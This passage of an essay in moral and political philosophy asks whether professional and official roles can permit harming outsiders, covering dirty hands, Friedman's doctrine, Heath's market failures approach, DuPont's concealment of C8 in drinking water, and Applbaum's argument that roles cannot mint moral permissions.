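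Some limits on officials remain however good the results would be. Nagel gives torture and massacre as examples of what these limits rule out, and he says an official must refuse if superiors order a "judicial murder". But he only outlines his view and doesn't say how much weaker the other limits become. The view supports taxation and prisons much better than a new and disputed use of force.

### Dirty hands

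In *Political Action*, Walzer (1973) argues that some official acts are both right and wrong. He imagines a politician who wins power by promising to end a colonial war and travels to the colony to negotiate. Rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings, set to go off within 24 hours, and the army has captured a rebel leader who probably knows where they are. The politician orders the man tortured to save the people in the buildings, though he still believes, as he always has, that torture is wrong.

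Walzer thinks the politician may have done the right thing in utilitarian terms but has also committed a moral crime, and so has dirty hands. On Nagel's account, a tax inspector who follows a fair law has nothing to repent, whereas Walzer's politician does. Walzer rejects the utilitarian suggestion that the guilt is just a useful feeling, because someone who believed that would have no reason to feel it. He compares two members of a firing squad who don't know whose rifles hold blanks. The uncertainty may properly comfort a man who thinks the execution is just. If it comforts a man who believes the prisoner is innocent, he can't hold that belief very seriously.

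Critics find it contradictory to say that someone is guilty of doing what he ought to do. A milder view is that the prisoner's claim was overridden but left a residue, such as a duty to compensate him. Walzer wants more than that, and is attracted to Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, whose heroes kill an official and accept their own execution as punishment. He admits that politicians rarely face any such punishment, largely because they act in an official capacity.

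On either view, the office doesn't make the torture innocent. The office may also add little to the case for torture, since a caretaker who had caught the rebel would have the same reason to save the people upstairs. Zaibert (2023), in *The Non-Political Foundations of the Problem of Dirty Hands*, argues that the problem isn't political at root. Walzer had already accepted that people can get their hands dirty in private life, but he thought that office brings a considerable responsibility for consequences, which the rest of us may avoid taking on. But the rebel didn't choose the politician. He is fighting a colonial government that presumably never gave him a vote, so the politician's duty to the voters at home does little to justify the torture to him.

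### Foreigners and future generations

A foreigner can be subject to a state's authority without having a vote there. If the French police arrest a Canadian tourist for theft, she can read the law, hire a lawyer, appeal and call her consulate. The same police would help her if someone stole her bag. Her jailer can give her nearly the same justification he could give a French thief. A fair hearing and the law's protection therefore seem to matter more in her case than a say in making the law.

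The official who approved the disposal of Bono's waste can point to a published law, a public inquiry and an elected minister, but the inquiry didn't hear the farmer across the border from Roland, and the minister doesn't answer to him. Nagel says that states may favour their own people, "though not at any cost whatever to the rest of the world". A state may favour them by providing clean water, but not by poisoning a foreigner's well. The two countries could set up a joint commission that heard people on both sides and could stop the dumping. Without something like it, the official needs a justification that doesn't rest on Roland's authority, such as an emergency or a risk as small as those the farmer's side imposes on Roland.

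People who aren't born yet can't attend any hearing. Suppose an official approves a radioactive waste site that will start to leak in 400 years, and her department's rules discount future harms by 3 per cent a year. Under those rules, one death today counts as much as about 136,000 deaths when the site starts to leak (1.03 to the power of 400). She may apply the rules correctly and publish her calculations, and still have treated the people who will drink the contaminated water as worth almost nothing.

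Future citizens differ from the farmer because they will probably inherit the country's hospitals and schools along with its waste, and every generation has to leave its successors something they didn't choose. So a rule that officials may never expose them to risk would be too strict. But future citizens can't vote out the official or make her dig up the waste. Wales has a commissioner to speak for future generations, which may improve decisions, though the commissioner answers to living people. The official's authority over her contemporaries gives her little reason to think she may pass on a grave danger for their convenience.

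### What a private role would need

States sometimes let private people use force on the state's behalf. In *Blitch v. Buchanan* (1930), a Florida court observed that the state had no office of executioner. It held that a statute could let people who weren't officers carry out some public functions if they followed the directions of an officer or tribunal and exercised no independent governmental judgment.

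That condition is demanding for a good moral reason. A company that runs a prison may lock the cells because a court has sentenced the people inside. But suppose the government pays the company by the day for each prisoner, and its guards can delay a man's release by reporting him for misconduct. The company is then deciding how long he stays, and it earns more the longer he does. The court's authority doesn't obviously cover that decision unless someone independent hears his side and can overrule the guards.

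Someone in a private role who claimed this kind of permission would therefore need a grant from a body with legitimate authority over the people harmed. The absence of a law against the harm isn't enough, because a legislature that has never considered a danger hasn't accepted it on anyone's behalf. The body would have to state publicly what the holder may do and to whom. The people affected would need a way to challenge the holder's decisions before someone he doesn't employ, and the body would need the power and the information to stop him.

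A company can't supply these things for itself by writing a code of conduct and appointing a committee to apply it, just as Sanson couldn't have authorised executions by consulting other executioners. Nagel suggests that a kind of public morality also applies to universities, charities and political parties, but large private bodies could owe the public impartiality without having a state's right to coerce. Even a proper grant of authority would extend only as far as the authority of the body that made it. Roland's parliament could license a private firm to bury waste near the border, with strict inspection and a right of appeal for every citizen, but the licence wouldn't bind the farmer on the other side, just as the disposal law didn't.

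## Business executives and the pursuit of profit

No court or legislature has given company executives authority over the people who live near their factories. A company's charter lets it own property, make contracts and limit what its owners can lose, but doesn't entitle it to put anyone in danger. Yet executives regularly make decisions that reduce outsiders' income or harm their health, and many would say they are only doing their jobs.

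An executive's job is to run the company for its shareholders. They can't watch how she uses their money, so the law makes her a fiduciary, who must be loyal to the company and manage its affairs with care. She closes plants that lose money, undercuts rivals and decides how much to spend on safety. Some people claim that because she does this for the owners, in a competitive market, she may harm outsiders in ways that would be wrong if she were acting for herself. Comparing business to poker doesn't support that claim, because the outsiders she harms are not players in the game.

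### What courts leave to executives

American courts rarely second-guess company directors' business decisions. Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that the directors were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed the decision was best for the company, so a shareholder who argues only that it was foolish will lose.

The rule protected Philip Wrigley, who controlled the Chicago Cubs baseball team and refused to install floodlights for night games. A shareholder sued in the 1960s, complaining that the club was losing money because Wrigley thought baseball was a daytime sport and worried about the effect of night games on the neighbourhood. An Illinois appeal court dismissed the case in 1968, because the shareholder had not alleged fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest.

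The business judgment rule makes sense between executives and shareholders, because judges know less about business than executives do, and shareholders chose to invest and can usually sell their shares. These reasons don't apply to a family living beside a chemical works. If a tank explodes and injures them, they can sue the company for negligence, and it can't defend itself by showing that its directors thought carefully about profit. Even between the company and its shareholders, the court decides only that it won't interfere, which doesn't imply that the executives' decision was right.

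The Cubs case also casts doubt on the common claim that the law forces executives to make as much money as they can. If Wrigley could refuse to install lights, an executive who spends more on safety than regulators require has little to fear from a shareholder's lawsuit. The board might replace her, but the risk of losing her job is not a legal duty to endanger anyone.

### Friedman's doctrine

The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known argument for putting the owners first. In *A Friedman doctrine* (1970), he described the executive as the owners' employee, who should normally make as much money as possible for them while keeping to the basic rules of society. But even Friedman didn't think the role permits every profitable act, since he included both the law and "ethical custom" in those rules and ended the article by requiring competition "without deception or fraud".

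Friedman objected to executives who spend company money on social goals, such as reducing pollution by more than the law or the company's own interest requires. The money comes from shareholders, from customers if prices rise, or from employees if wages fall. He thought such an executive was in effect imposing a tax and deciding how to spend it, though nobody had elected her and no court or legislature checked her. She probably wouldn't know how to spend it well, since running a company well doesn't make someone an expert on inflation or poverty. She was free to support good causes with her own money, or to resign.

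This argument is persuasive when an executive gives $5 million of the company's money to her favourite opera house. It is less persuasive about pollution, because it assumes that the owners are entitled to the money the company saves by polluting. A gardener isn't taxing his employer when he uses her petrol to drive her rubbish to the tip instead of throwing it over the neighbour's fence.

The comparison with taxes also counts against the polluter. An executive who lets toxic smoke drift over a village is deciding who will be harmed, how badly and for whose benefit, and the villagers didn't elect her. Friedman had recognised the problem in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), where he wrote that someone who pollutes a stream is "forcing others to exchange good water for bad". He saw this as a reason for governments to act. But governments often act late, and until they do, his doctrine protects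 the villagers only through ethical custom, which he didn't explain. If he meant the customs of the industry, polluters would be setting their own limits.

Rodin (2005) avoids this difficulty by distinguishing minimal obligations, which come from justice and people's rights, from maximal ones, such as duties of aid and generosity. Arrangements between owners and managers can change who has the maximal obligations, but the minimal ones bind everybody. On this view, shareholders may tell an executive to leave charity to them, but they may not hire her to poison a well, because they have no permission to poison it themselves.

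### The market failures approach

Heath doesn't base the executive's permission on the owners' wishes. He bases it on what competition does for everyone else.

When two petrol stations face each other across a road and one cuts its price, the other has to follow, and both earn less. The owners would do better if they agreed to keep prices high, but drivers would pay more and some would go without. Competition also makes prices reflect how scarce things are, which helps people decide what to make and buy. So Heath thinks an owner may cut his price without asking how he would like it if the station opposite did the same to him. For similar reasons, managers may bargain hard and dismiss unproductive staff.

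The benefit Heath has in mind is Pareto efficiency. A situation is Pareto efficient if no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Economists have proved that a perfectly competitive market is Pareto efficient, but only under strict conditions. Buyers and sellers must have the same information, no firm may be powerful enough to set prices, and every firm must bear the costs it creates. When a market is inefficient because such a condition isn't met, economists call this a market failure. Heath argues that managers may pursue profit but not by exploiting market failures, so his view is known as the market failures approach.

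One of his examples involves a concealed danger. Investigators traced a 1994 epidemic of lead poisoning in Hungary to paprika. Producers had been grinding up old paint, much of it containing lead, and adding it to the spice to improve the colour. Buyers couldn't tell the difference, so honest producers were under pressure to do the same. This competition gave producers no reason to make better paprika.

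Heath treats pollution and threats to other people's safety in the same way. A firm that leaves these costs to people outside the transaction has shifted part of its production cost without making the product any cheaper to produce. He thinks managers are usually best placed to know whether they are reducing costs or shifting them.

Executives should show restraint even where the law doesn't require it, since legislators can't foresee every trick. Heath gives the example of Enron, an energy company whose traders exploited the rules of California's electricity market. Lawyers advised that one strategy, which involved sending power out of the state, seemed to present no problem "other than a public-relations risk", because the exports might have contributed to a power emergency that California had declared the day before. Heath is even more critical of firms that exploit a market failure and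 then lobby against a rule that would correct it, as the petroleum industry did when governments moved to ban leaded petrol.

In a review of Heath's *Ethics for Capitalists*, Pouryousefi (2023) writes that Heath offers people in business a "selective exemption" from conventional morality. Baily (2024) replies in *Reconciling Traditional Morality and the Morality of Competition* that Heath hasn't shown that competition has a separate morality, and that ordinary morality can accommodate competitive acts. The example of a baker who ruins a rival by making better bread seems to support Baily, since the rival never had a claim to keep his customers. Even if Heath is right about the exemption, it depends on the good that competition does, so it doesn't cover profits made by shifting costs onto bystanders.

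### A cheaper tank

A paint company stores solvent beside a village. Single-walled tanks cost it $1 million a year less than double-walled ones, but they create a one-in-500 chance each year of a fire that would kill 100 villagers. The expected number of deaths is 0.2 a year (1/500 × 100). At $13 million a death, the figure US transport officials use, the expected cost to the villagers is $2.6 million a year. After subtracting the company's saving, the net loss is $1.6 million a year.

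If the company passes the saving on to its customers, some of the $1 million goes to them, but the total stays the same. A rival with safer tanks has to charge more and may lose sales to the company, even though the rival's paint costs less to make once the danger to the villagers is included.

Now suppose the cheaper tanks save $4 million a year. Although they might seem efficient, since they save $1.4 million more than they cost the villagers, the villagers are still $2.6 million worse off. The company therefore can't say that its profit came from an exchange that left nobody worse off. It could try to arrange one by telling the villagers about the danger and offering them $3 million a year to accept it. If they all agreed, they would gain $400,000 a year and the company would still gain $1 million. If the company says nothing and keeps the $4 million, it doesn't know whether they would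 have agreed.

### Objections from both sides

Endörfer and Larue (2022) argue in *What's the Point of Efficiency?* that Heath allows too much, because his approach permits severe harm even in a perfect market. In their example, Ann grows red apples and Bob grows blue ones. Blue apples become fashionable, the price of red ones collapses, and Ann, who has no savings, starves. Ann's loss came entirely through a change in prices, which isn't a market failure, so Heath's rules don't forbid anything that Bob or his customers did.

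It isn't clear that Bob wronged Ann, since she had no claim that people should go on liking red apples. Her strong claim not to starve seems to be a claim on her whole society, and Heath can say that the government should tax the winners to help her. This answer works only where a government will do so. If a fuel company buys so much maize that families in a poor country can't afford to eat, and no state helps them, Heath's approach still gives no grounds for faulting the company. This is a serious gap, because those families weren't party to the sale and have nobody else to protect them. *Between Market Failures and Justice Failures* (Blunden 2022) reports a related complaint from Abraham Singer, who thinks Heath is wrong to give managers no duties based on equality.

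Heath's explanation of the wrong in the tank case also seems incomplete. The villagers would object mainly to being put in danger without being asked, rather than to inefficiency in the market for paint, and they could still object if an economist showed that the tanks were worth it overall. Endörfer and Larue's proposed revision comes closer to this complaint. They would tolerate some market failures but forbid market participants to exploit those that foreseeably do serious harm to third parties, because these people end up worse off without having consented or received compensation.

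Other critics think Heath demands too much. He admits, in a passage Endörfer and Larue quote, that a firm that was alone in following his rules "would be quickly eliminated from the marketplace". Managers can't know how much pollution is efficient, since they would have to know how much everyone downstream would accept and at what price. Real markets never meet all the conditions for efficiency, and Heath himself points out that when one condition fails, meeting the others may not improve matters. Steinberg (2017), in *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World*, objects that the approach doesn't apply in a world like ours. Moriarty concludes that we must look elsewhere to learn what real businesspeople ought to do.

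These are good objections to a general duty to behave as though markets were perfect, but they are much weaker against a duty not to endanger the village. The paint company's managers can know, without working out the efficient price of solvent, that a fire would kill people who had no say about the tanks.

The threat of losing business is a more serious difficulty. As Heath says, a surgeon who performs unnecessary operations doesn't pressure other surgeons to do the same, whereas a firm that cuts corners does pressure its rivals. He thinks this pressure may excuse a manager but doesn't make her conduct permissible. That seems right, since the villagers' claim is no weaker when another company buys cheap tanks. Her excuse is better if safe tanks would close the firm and put 400 people out of work than if they would cost her a bonus. She can also ask for a rule that binds her rivals, which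 would remove much of the pressure.

### The tobacco lobbyist

Nick Naylor, the tobacco lobbyist in Russell's example, works to prevent such rules. In the film he appears on a talk show with a teenage cancer patient and argues that the industry wants its customers to stay alive. Later he persuades legislators to keep poison labels off cigarette packs. He equivocates and changes the subject, but he avoids outright lies.

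Russell thinks little of the aims of Naylor's role but treats it as legitimate, because selling tobacco is legal and a democracy lets businesses hire people to argue for them. The job allows Naylor to set smokers' health aside but doesn't require it, so critics can hold him to account for doing so. He could, for instance, oppose a cigarette tax without opposing the labels.

Naylor takes the option every time and enjoys seeing how far he can stretch it. In Russell's view, a person of integrity wouldn't use such permissions "for all they are worth".

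Russell calls Naylor's conduct permissible only in the "thin sense of being within his role rights", so Naylor can act permissibly and still deserve moral criticism. This kind of permission may give other people a reason not to silence him or stop him from working, but his conduct may still be wrong.

Even the thin permission looks doubtful on Heath's approach, which Russell considers the best example of filtering in business ethics. If buyers underestimate the danger of smoking, tobacco companies profit from a market failure, and Naylor helps preserve it by fighting warning labels. Smoking also harms people who haven't bought anything, such as children who breathe their parents' smoke.

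### DuPont and its neighbours' water

In 1984 managers at the chemical company DuPont had to decide whether to keep exposing people to C8, also known as PFOA, which the company used to make Teflon at a plant on the Ohio River in West Virginia. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, had told the company about a study that found eye defects in the fetuses of rats given C8, and DuPont had temporarily moved women out of jobs that exposed them to it. In 1984 employees found C8 in tap water from communities near the plant.

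DuPont managers met that May at the company's headquarters in Delaware to discuss ways of reducing C8 emissions. According to a summary of the meeting, none of the options was "economically attractive", and they might threaten the future of that part of the business. The managers expected the company's medical and legal departments to favour eliminating the emissions altogether. They also agreed that, based on the information they and 3M had, long exposure to small amounts of C8 was not a health hazard. DuPont kept using C8, and for more than fifteen years it didn't tell the people who were drinking it.

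The facts became public after a farmer whose cattle were dying sued the company in 1999 and his lawyer, Robert Bilott, obtained its internal documents. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $16.5 million to settle the US Environmental Protection Agency's claims that it had withheld information about the chemical. By 2012 a panel of independent scientists had found probable links between C8 and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. In 2017 DuPont and a company it had spun off settled about 3,500 lawsuits for $671 million without admitting fault.

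DuPont's main defence was that nobody at the company had known that such small amounts of the chemical could harm the neighbours. If the managers sincerely believed the amounts were safe, they are less to blame than people who knowingly caused cancer. But they were unsure enough to test the water, and that uncertainty was a reason to tell the neighbours the results. The neighbours could then have bought bottled water or demanded a filter.

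DuPont also said it had complied with the law, and for most of this time regulators had set no limit on C8 in drinking water. But regulators had not considered the danger and accepted it on the residents' behalf. They could hardly have done so without the information DuPont was withholding.

The cost of reducing emissions doesn't justify the decision either. Roy Shapira and Luigi Zingales, who studied DuPont's internal documents, concluded in 2017 that polluting had been rational for the company, given how likely it was to be caught, but very harmful to society. On Heath's approach, DuPont profited from a market failure, because it harmed its neighbours and concealed the harm from them. Its managers couldn't say that their duty to shareholders left them no choice, since a court that allowed Wrigley to go without floodlights would be very unlikely to have punished them for keeping a chemical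 out of other people's drinking water.

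## The argument that no role can authorise violating persons

The lawyer, the soldier and the executive defend harming outsiders in different ways, and each defence has its own difficulties, but Applbaum thinks such defences share a weakness. He writes that institutions and the roles they create "ordinarily cannot mint moral permissions" to do what would otherwise be wrong. On his view, a profession can't make deceit permissible just by treating it as permissible, even though a society can turn paper into money by treating it as money.

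His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone who fills a role is still a person.
2. A person faces all the reasons that apply to persons.
3. Those reasons include other people's claims not to be mistreated.
4. A convention can't cancel someone's claim unless she has sufficient reason to accept the convention.
5. The rules of a role are conventions, and the people they harm ordinarily have no such reason.
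6. So a role ordinarily can't make it permissible to mistreat them.

### The premises

Suppose a campaign strategist puts out a false story that a rival candidate took bribes from a local dentist. The story deceives voters, damages the candidate and drives away half the dentist's patients, though he has no part in the election.

The first premise is hard to deny. The woman who approved the story is the same woman who collects her children from school that afternoon, and the dentist's complaint still applies to her when she goes home.

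The second premise is more controversial. In a passage Russell quotes, Applbaum says that people in roles "face all the reasons for action that apply to persons simply". But as Russell notes, Applbaum also thinks a role can create a duty to do something that would otherwise be merely permissible. If the strategist has agreed to write a speech by Friday, she has to write it. One reason a role might create duties more easily than permissions is that the duty to write the speech binds the strategist, who took the job, while a permission to spread the story would expose the dentist to harm.

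The third premise is only that the dentist's claim is one of the reasons that apply to the strategist. The dentist would make the same claim against a neighbour who spread a false story about her.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Suppose all the country's campaign strategists sign a code that allows false stories about bribery. A strategist who has signed it may have little right to complain when a rival uses the same trick on her. But the code gives the dentist no reason to put up with losing his patients, because the strategists' convenience isn't a reason for him to accept it. The premise requires a reason that applies to him, but it doesn't require his consent. A burglar, for example, may have sufficient reason to accept a fair court's verdict without having agreed to anything.

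The first half of the fifth premise is practice positivism, the view that the rules of a role are whatever they happen to be. The second half is a generalisation about the people such rules harm, so it may have exceptions.

### Reasonable acceptance

The dentist's claim could remain in force and still be outweighed by something more important, so the argument needs an account of what could justify overriding it. Applbaum takes his account from contractualism, the family of moral theories on which an act must be justifiable to each person it affects. His test is whether the strategist could give everyone she burdens a reason they would accept if they were reasonable.

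The words "if they were reasonable" matter because people's actual reactions are a poor guide. A burglar may reject every argument for sending him to prison, but his refusal counts for little if he expects the police to protect his own house. A very forgiving dentist might accept anything, but his good nature wouldn't make the story permissible.

The strategist could tell the dentist that hard-fought elections keep governments honest, which benefits him along with everyone else. He could accept this as a reason for letting candidates attack each other's records. But it is a poor reason for inventing bribes, as she did, because false accusations make it harder for voters to tell which candidates are honest.

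Critics may complain that "reasonable" is too vague to settle disputes, and Applbaum deliberately doesn't choose between competing versions of contractualism. But even a rough version of the test requires the strategist to justify her conduct to the dentist himself, and she can't do that by pointing to how much other people gained.

### Violating a person and violating a right

Applbaum says that violating a person means denying or damaging her capacity for moral agency, roughly her ability to decide for herself how to act. Deceit can do this by giving her false beliefs on which to base her choice. Coercion does it by replacing her choice with someone else's, and killing her ends her capacity to choose.

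Some philosophers hold that violating a person is wrong even when it would prevent more violations. Frances Kamm argues that moral prohibitions give people a status she calls inviolability. Suppose morality allowed us to kill one person to stop a murderer killing five. The five would be more likely to survive, but all six would be less inviolable, because it would be permissible to kill any of them in similar circumstances. In a passage Richardson quotes, Kamm says the permission lowers their status even if nobody acts on it. *The Coptown Case* describes inviolable status as having an entitlement that nobody may violate, even to minimise violations of it.

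Inviolability may not be all that matters to a person's status. A morality that permitted killing one person to save five might honour people in another way, by giving more weight to their need for rescue. But if Kamm is right, it can seem that violating a right is never permissible. If so, no argument for an adversarial profession that deceives or coerces people could succeed.

Applbaum allows that it may be contradictory to violate a right to show that rights are inviolable. But he thinks that persons, rather than rights, have inviolable status, so he sees no contradiction in violating a right to honour that status.

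Suppose kidnappers seize one in ten residents of a remote valley every year. The police could almost end the kidnappings by stopping every car at gunpoint and holding everyone in it for ten minutes. Innocent drivers have a right not to be held at gunpoint, and that right exists to protect them. But if the police always respect it, every driver will face a far greater risk of being kidnapped, which is a far worse form of coercion. An officer can tell each driver that the roadblock protects her from this.

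A constraint like this is self-defeating, because following it exposes people to more of what it forbids. Applbaum suggests that violating someone could pass the test of reasonable acceptance when the constraint against it is self-defeating, or when it is "Pareto-inferior". A constraint is Pareto-inferior if dropping it would leave some people better off and nobody worse off.

### Total benefit and no one worse off

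Defenders of a harmful practice often say that it does more good than harm. Applbaum considers this alongside a second claim, that the practice benefits some people and leaves nobody worse off on balance. He thinks the first claim may be true but doesn't justify much. The second would justify a great deal, but he thinks it is false of the practices he examines. Economists similarly distinguish Pareto from Kaldor–Hicks efficiency, which Rauterberg (2016) calls the two principal conceptions of efficiency. A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes someone better off and no one worse off. It is a Kaldor–Hicks improvement if the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers, even if they never do.

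Suppose a deadly infection reaches an island of 1,000 people, 100 of whom are dockworkers. If the authorities do nothing, each person has a one-in-50 chance of dying. The constables could confine everyone at home for two weeks, or they could lock the dockworkers in a warehouse where the infection is already spreading, which would protect everyone else.

| Policy | Expected deaths among 100 dockworkers | Expected deaths among 900 others | Total |
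|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Confine everyone at home | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2 |
| Lock the dockworkers in the warehouse | 10 | 2 | 12 |

Both orders use force, and both reduce the total number of deaths. If everyone would rather spend two weeks at home than face a one-in-50 chance of dying, the first order improves everyone's prospects. A constable can tell any islander, dockworker or not, that it cuts her risk from one in 50 to one in 500. The warehouse order saves eight lives compared with doing nothing, but it raises each dockworker's risk from one in 50 to one in 10, so the only reason the constable can give the dockworkers is other people's safety.

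"No one is worse off" can refer to people's prospects or to how things turn out. Under the first order, a woman confined with her infected brother may end up worse off because she dies when she would have survived at a friend's home. But nobody could have known this before the order was made, and she had as much reason as anyone to want the order.

A professional can also make the claim look true by choosing a convenient comparison. Suppose a woman injured by the Dalkon Shield would recover nothing if there were no courts, $20,000 from courts that allow humiliating questions, and $30,000 from courts that forbid them. The company's lawyer could say that the legal system, questions included, leaves her $20,000 better off. But that benefit comes from the courts, and the questions cost her $10,000. He has to show that the tactic he is defending does not itself leave her worse off.

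Even then, leaving someone no worse off isn't always enough to justify violating her. A burglar who takes $100 from a drawer and leaves $200 in its place has still broken into the house. The constables in the island case also have the excuse that no islander could get the same protection by making her own arrangements, whereas the burglar could have asked the owner to agree to the exchange.

### Three defences from the whole system

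Most professionals who appeal to good results mean the results of a whole system. In *The Invisible Hand in Legal and Political Theory*, Vermeule (2010) observes that theorists have defended the separation of powers, free speech, the adversary system and the common law by comparing them to markets. Other theorists have sharply criticised each comparison, mostly without looking at the debates in other fields.

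Applbaum distinguishes three versions of the idea. In a division of moral labour, specialists each attend to one value and the system combines their work. For example, one official protects forests while another builds roads, and they need not be opponents. In a balance of opponents, each side pushes against the other, and the result goes wrong if one side pushes less hard. In Adam Smith's invisible hand, competition produces a good result that no competitor needs to aim at. Each competitor is replaceable, so no single competitor's actions change the outcome.

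The balance of opponents and the invisible hand support different excuses. A trial lawyer who relies on the first says her effort is essential, while a trader who relies on the second says his is insignificant. Nobody can consistently say both about the same act. If the trial would go wrong without the lawyer's deceit, she is responsible for much of what it does to the witness. If the trial would go just as well without the deceit, the good of the trial gives her no reason to deceive.

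The claims also differ in strength. The strongest is that everyone does best if all actors pursue narrow aims, as some economists say of perfect markets. A weaker claim is that if some people are going to act as partisans, everyone should, even though it might be better if nobody did. People often defend training soldiers this way. The weakest claim is that the system was designed with partisan behaviour in mind and neutralises its bad effects, which is how Applbaum reads James Madison's defence of separated powers. This may be a good reason to adopt a constitution, but it is hardly a reason to act as a partisan.

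Each version also depends on a mechanism that has to work. Heath compares training harder for a race with taking steroids. When one runner trains harder, the others must too, which takes up their time but gives spectators better races. When one runner takes steroids, the others are under pressure to do the same, and they damage their health. In 1994 associates of the figure skater Tonya Harding arranged an attack on her rival Nancy Kerrigan's knee. All three are ways of trying to win, but only training helps to produce the good that makes the contest worthwhile. A strategist who says that political competition produces honest government likewise has to explain how false stories about dentists contribute to it.

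Heath reads Applbaum as saying that adversarial conduct is often wrong considered by itself but may be permissible once we count the benefits of the system. Applbaum is less accommodating than this suggests, since he thinks good consequences alone are unlikely to satisfy the people who bear the burden. Heath calls the position "somewhat tricky", because it treats competitors partly as means to other people's benefit. The difficulty is worse for bystanders, who never joined the competition.

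Applbaum's last case concerns Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. In October 1973 Cox insisted on obtaining tapes of President Nixon's conversations, and Nixon ordered the Justice Department to dismiss him. The attorney general and his deputy refused and left office, and the solicitor general, Robert Bork, carried out the order. On a generous view of separated powers, all of them might have acted rightly, because each played a part and the courts and Congress could correct any excess. Applbaum concludes that, on plausible assumptions, obeying Nixon violated political liberties and met none of the tests for a permissible violation. The system did correct Nixon, who resigned the following August, but that doesn't show that obeying him was right.

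### Why the system doesn't make the harm accidental

Many people think harm is easier to justify when it is a side effect than when it is intended. An ambulance driver who splashes a pedestrian on the way to a hospital, for example, isn't trying to soak him. A lawyer who makes a truthful witness look like a liar might similarly argue that she is serving the trial's purpose, which is justice, and that the harm to the witness is a regrettable side effect.

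Applbaum rejects this defence because the good aim belongs to the institution, while the lawyer has a plan of her own. As Applbaum puts it, "Invisible hands don't violate people—people violate people." The lawyer plans to win by making the jurors disbelieve the witness, so her plan fails if they believe him, whereas the ambulance driver's plan succeeds just as well if the pedestrian jumps clear. She can't turn her means into a side effect by mentioning a larger purpose.

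This reply applies only to harm that is part of someone's plan. The baker who ruins his rival may have wanted only to sell bread, but he wrongs nobody, so he doesn't need the defence.

### What a designer may allow

Professionals also appeal to the difference between doing harm and allowing it. An institution's rule-makers often have good reason to allow things that are wrong. Heath mentions athletes who use asthma drugs to improve their breathing before a race. Officials allow the drugs because they can't reliably tell which athletes have asthma, and they may be right to do so, since a ban would keep out people who need treatment. A healthy runner who invents symptoms is still cheating in spirit, and he can't defend himself by saying that the officials were right to allow the drugs.

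The officials allow him to take the drug, but he is the one who takes it. Applbaum thinks that defenders of adversarial roles overlook this difference when they infer that people's conduct within an institution is justified because the institution is. Good institutions need room for error and disagreement. A society may benefit from its members holding many conflicting beliefs, but this gives none of them a reason to adopt or spread a belief she thinks is false.

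In legal ethics, for example, Monroe Freedman thought it fair to publicly challenge lawyers to justify taking on a particular client. But on the position Wendel describes, once a lawyer has accepted the client, nobody can morally criticise her for unsavoury tactics that serve the client's lawful ends, because lawyers need space for creative advocacy. That need is a good reason for a bar association not to punish every unkind question, but it doesn't show that a lawyer was right to ask one or that other people shouldn't criticise her for it.

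Sometimes the rules require an act instead of merely allowing it, and then the people who wrote them share the blame. But if the rules required a lawyer to humiliate truthful witnesses, she would still be the one asking the questions, so both the rule and her compliance with it would be wrong.

### Whether people in roles face every reason

Russell rejects the second premise because, on his filtering model, a legitimate role bars its holder from acting on some reasons. He argues that someone who takes up a role commits herself, as a person, to acting as the role requires.

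But the argument still works without its second premise. Even if the strategist's role forbids her to consider the dentist's interests, her commitment to it concerns only what she should do, like the order to take the tradesman's van. The fourth premise is about the dentist, who made no commitment and so keeps his claim. Applbaum's conclusion also doesn't count against Linda Keen, the nuclear regulator whom Russell admires, because she didn't need a special permission to refuse to approve the Chalk River reactor.

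Tim Dare's objection is more fundamental, because he thinks that how the law settles moral disagreements determines how a lawyer should act. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, the first generation of philosophers of legal ethics tended to agree with Applbaum that lawyers must justify their acts in ordinary moral terms. Later writers such as Dare disagreed. In his view, a lawyer who asks whether each witness could reasonably accept her questions reopens a question the law has settled.

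But a settlement can alter a person's claims only if he has reason to accept it (the fourth premise). A citizen who relies on the courts may well have such a reason, at least when their rules are fair and he can help to change them. If so, Dare has found a case that satisfies the premise, and the permission comes from the law's authority over that citizen. The permission doesn't extend to people who are not party to the settlement, such as the campers below the dam.

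### The consequentialist's reply

A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, can reject the test altogether. On the figures above, refusing to lock up the dockworkers leads to eight more deaths, and she might ask why the eight people who die should accept that. This is a real problem for Applbaum's view, and it gets worse as the numbers grow. If locking up the dockworkers would save 8,000 people instead of eight, many people who now oppose it would change their minds.

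Applbaum writes for readers who already suspect that morality is more than adding up benefits and burdens, and he sets aside versions of consequentialism that accommodate that suspicion. He doesn't try to refute a reader who would lock up the dockworkers without regret, and she will find little in the argument to change her mind.

She still has little reason to think that roles create permissions. If locking the warehouse is justified because it saves eight lives, anyone able to lock the door would be justified in doing it, constable or not. A role may put someone in a position to do good, or give others a reason to trust her judgment, but the results are what justify the act. She also has to count the results of the particular act, which may be slight even when the institution does a great deal of good, as Wasserman argued about a single breach of confidence.

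### How much "ordinarily" gives away

Most professionals would like to think their case is exceptional. If the claim is only that roles "ordinarily" can't create permissions, the strategist may agree with Applbaum and add that this election is exceptionally important.

His exceptions don't help her, because they depend on the position of the person harmed, not on how important the work is. She would have to show that the dentist is no worse off, that he would suffer worse deceit without such stories, or that he is a willing player in a game and owes it to others to share its burdens. The dentist can check these claims against his own circumstances, and they are all false.

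Without the word "ordinarily", the conclusion would wrongly condemn a jailer who locks up a burglar after a fair trial. The word allows for cases like this one, where the person harmed has sufficient reason to accept the institution's authority.

### Deceit, force and risk

Applbaum's main examples are deceit, coercion and violence. Much of what officials and executives do to outsiders, however, is expose them to dangers that may never materialise. The argument already covers some of this conduct. A company that hides a danger from its neighbours, as DuPont did with C8, interferes with their ability to decide what to drink, even if nobody falls ill.

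The argument is harder to apply to danger that a company imposes openly. Suppose the paint company tells the village about its single-walled tanks and installs them anyway. If no fire breaks out, it hasn't damaged anyone's capacity for agency. If deciding for the villagers is enough to deny their agency, then every driver who passes a pedestrian arguably does the same. The company also isn't trying to start a fire, so a fire would be a side effect of its decision, whereas a lawyer who deceives someone does so intentionally.

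The argument therefore needs the additional premise that people have a claim against being put in danger as well as against being hurt. McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, defends a right that other people not impose risks of harm on us. The claim can't be absolute, since careful drivers impose some risk on everyone they pass without wronging them.

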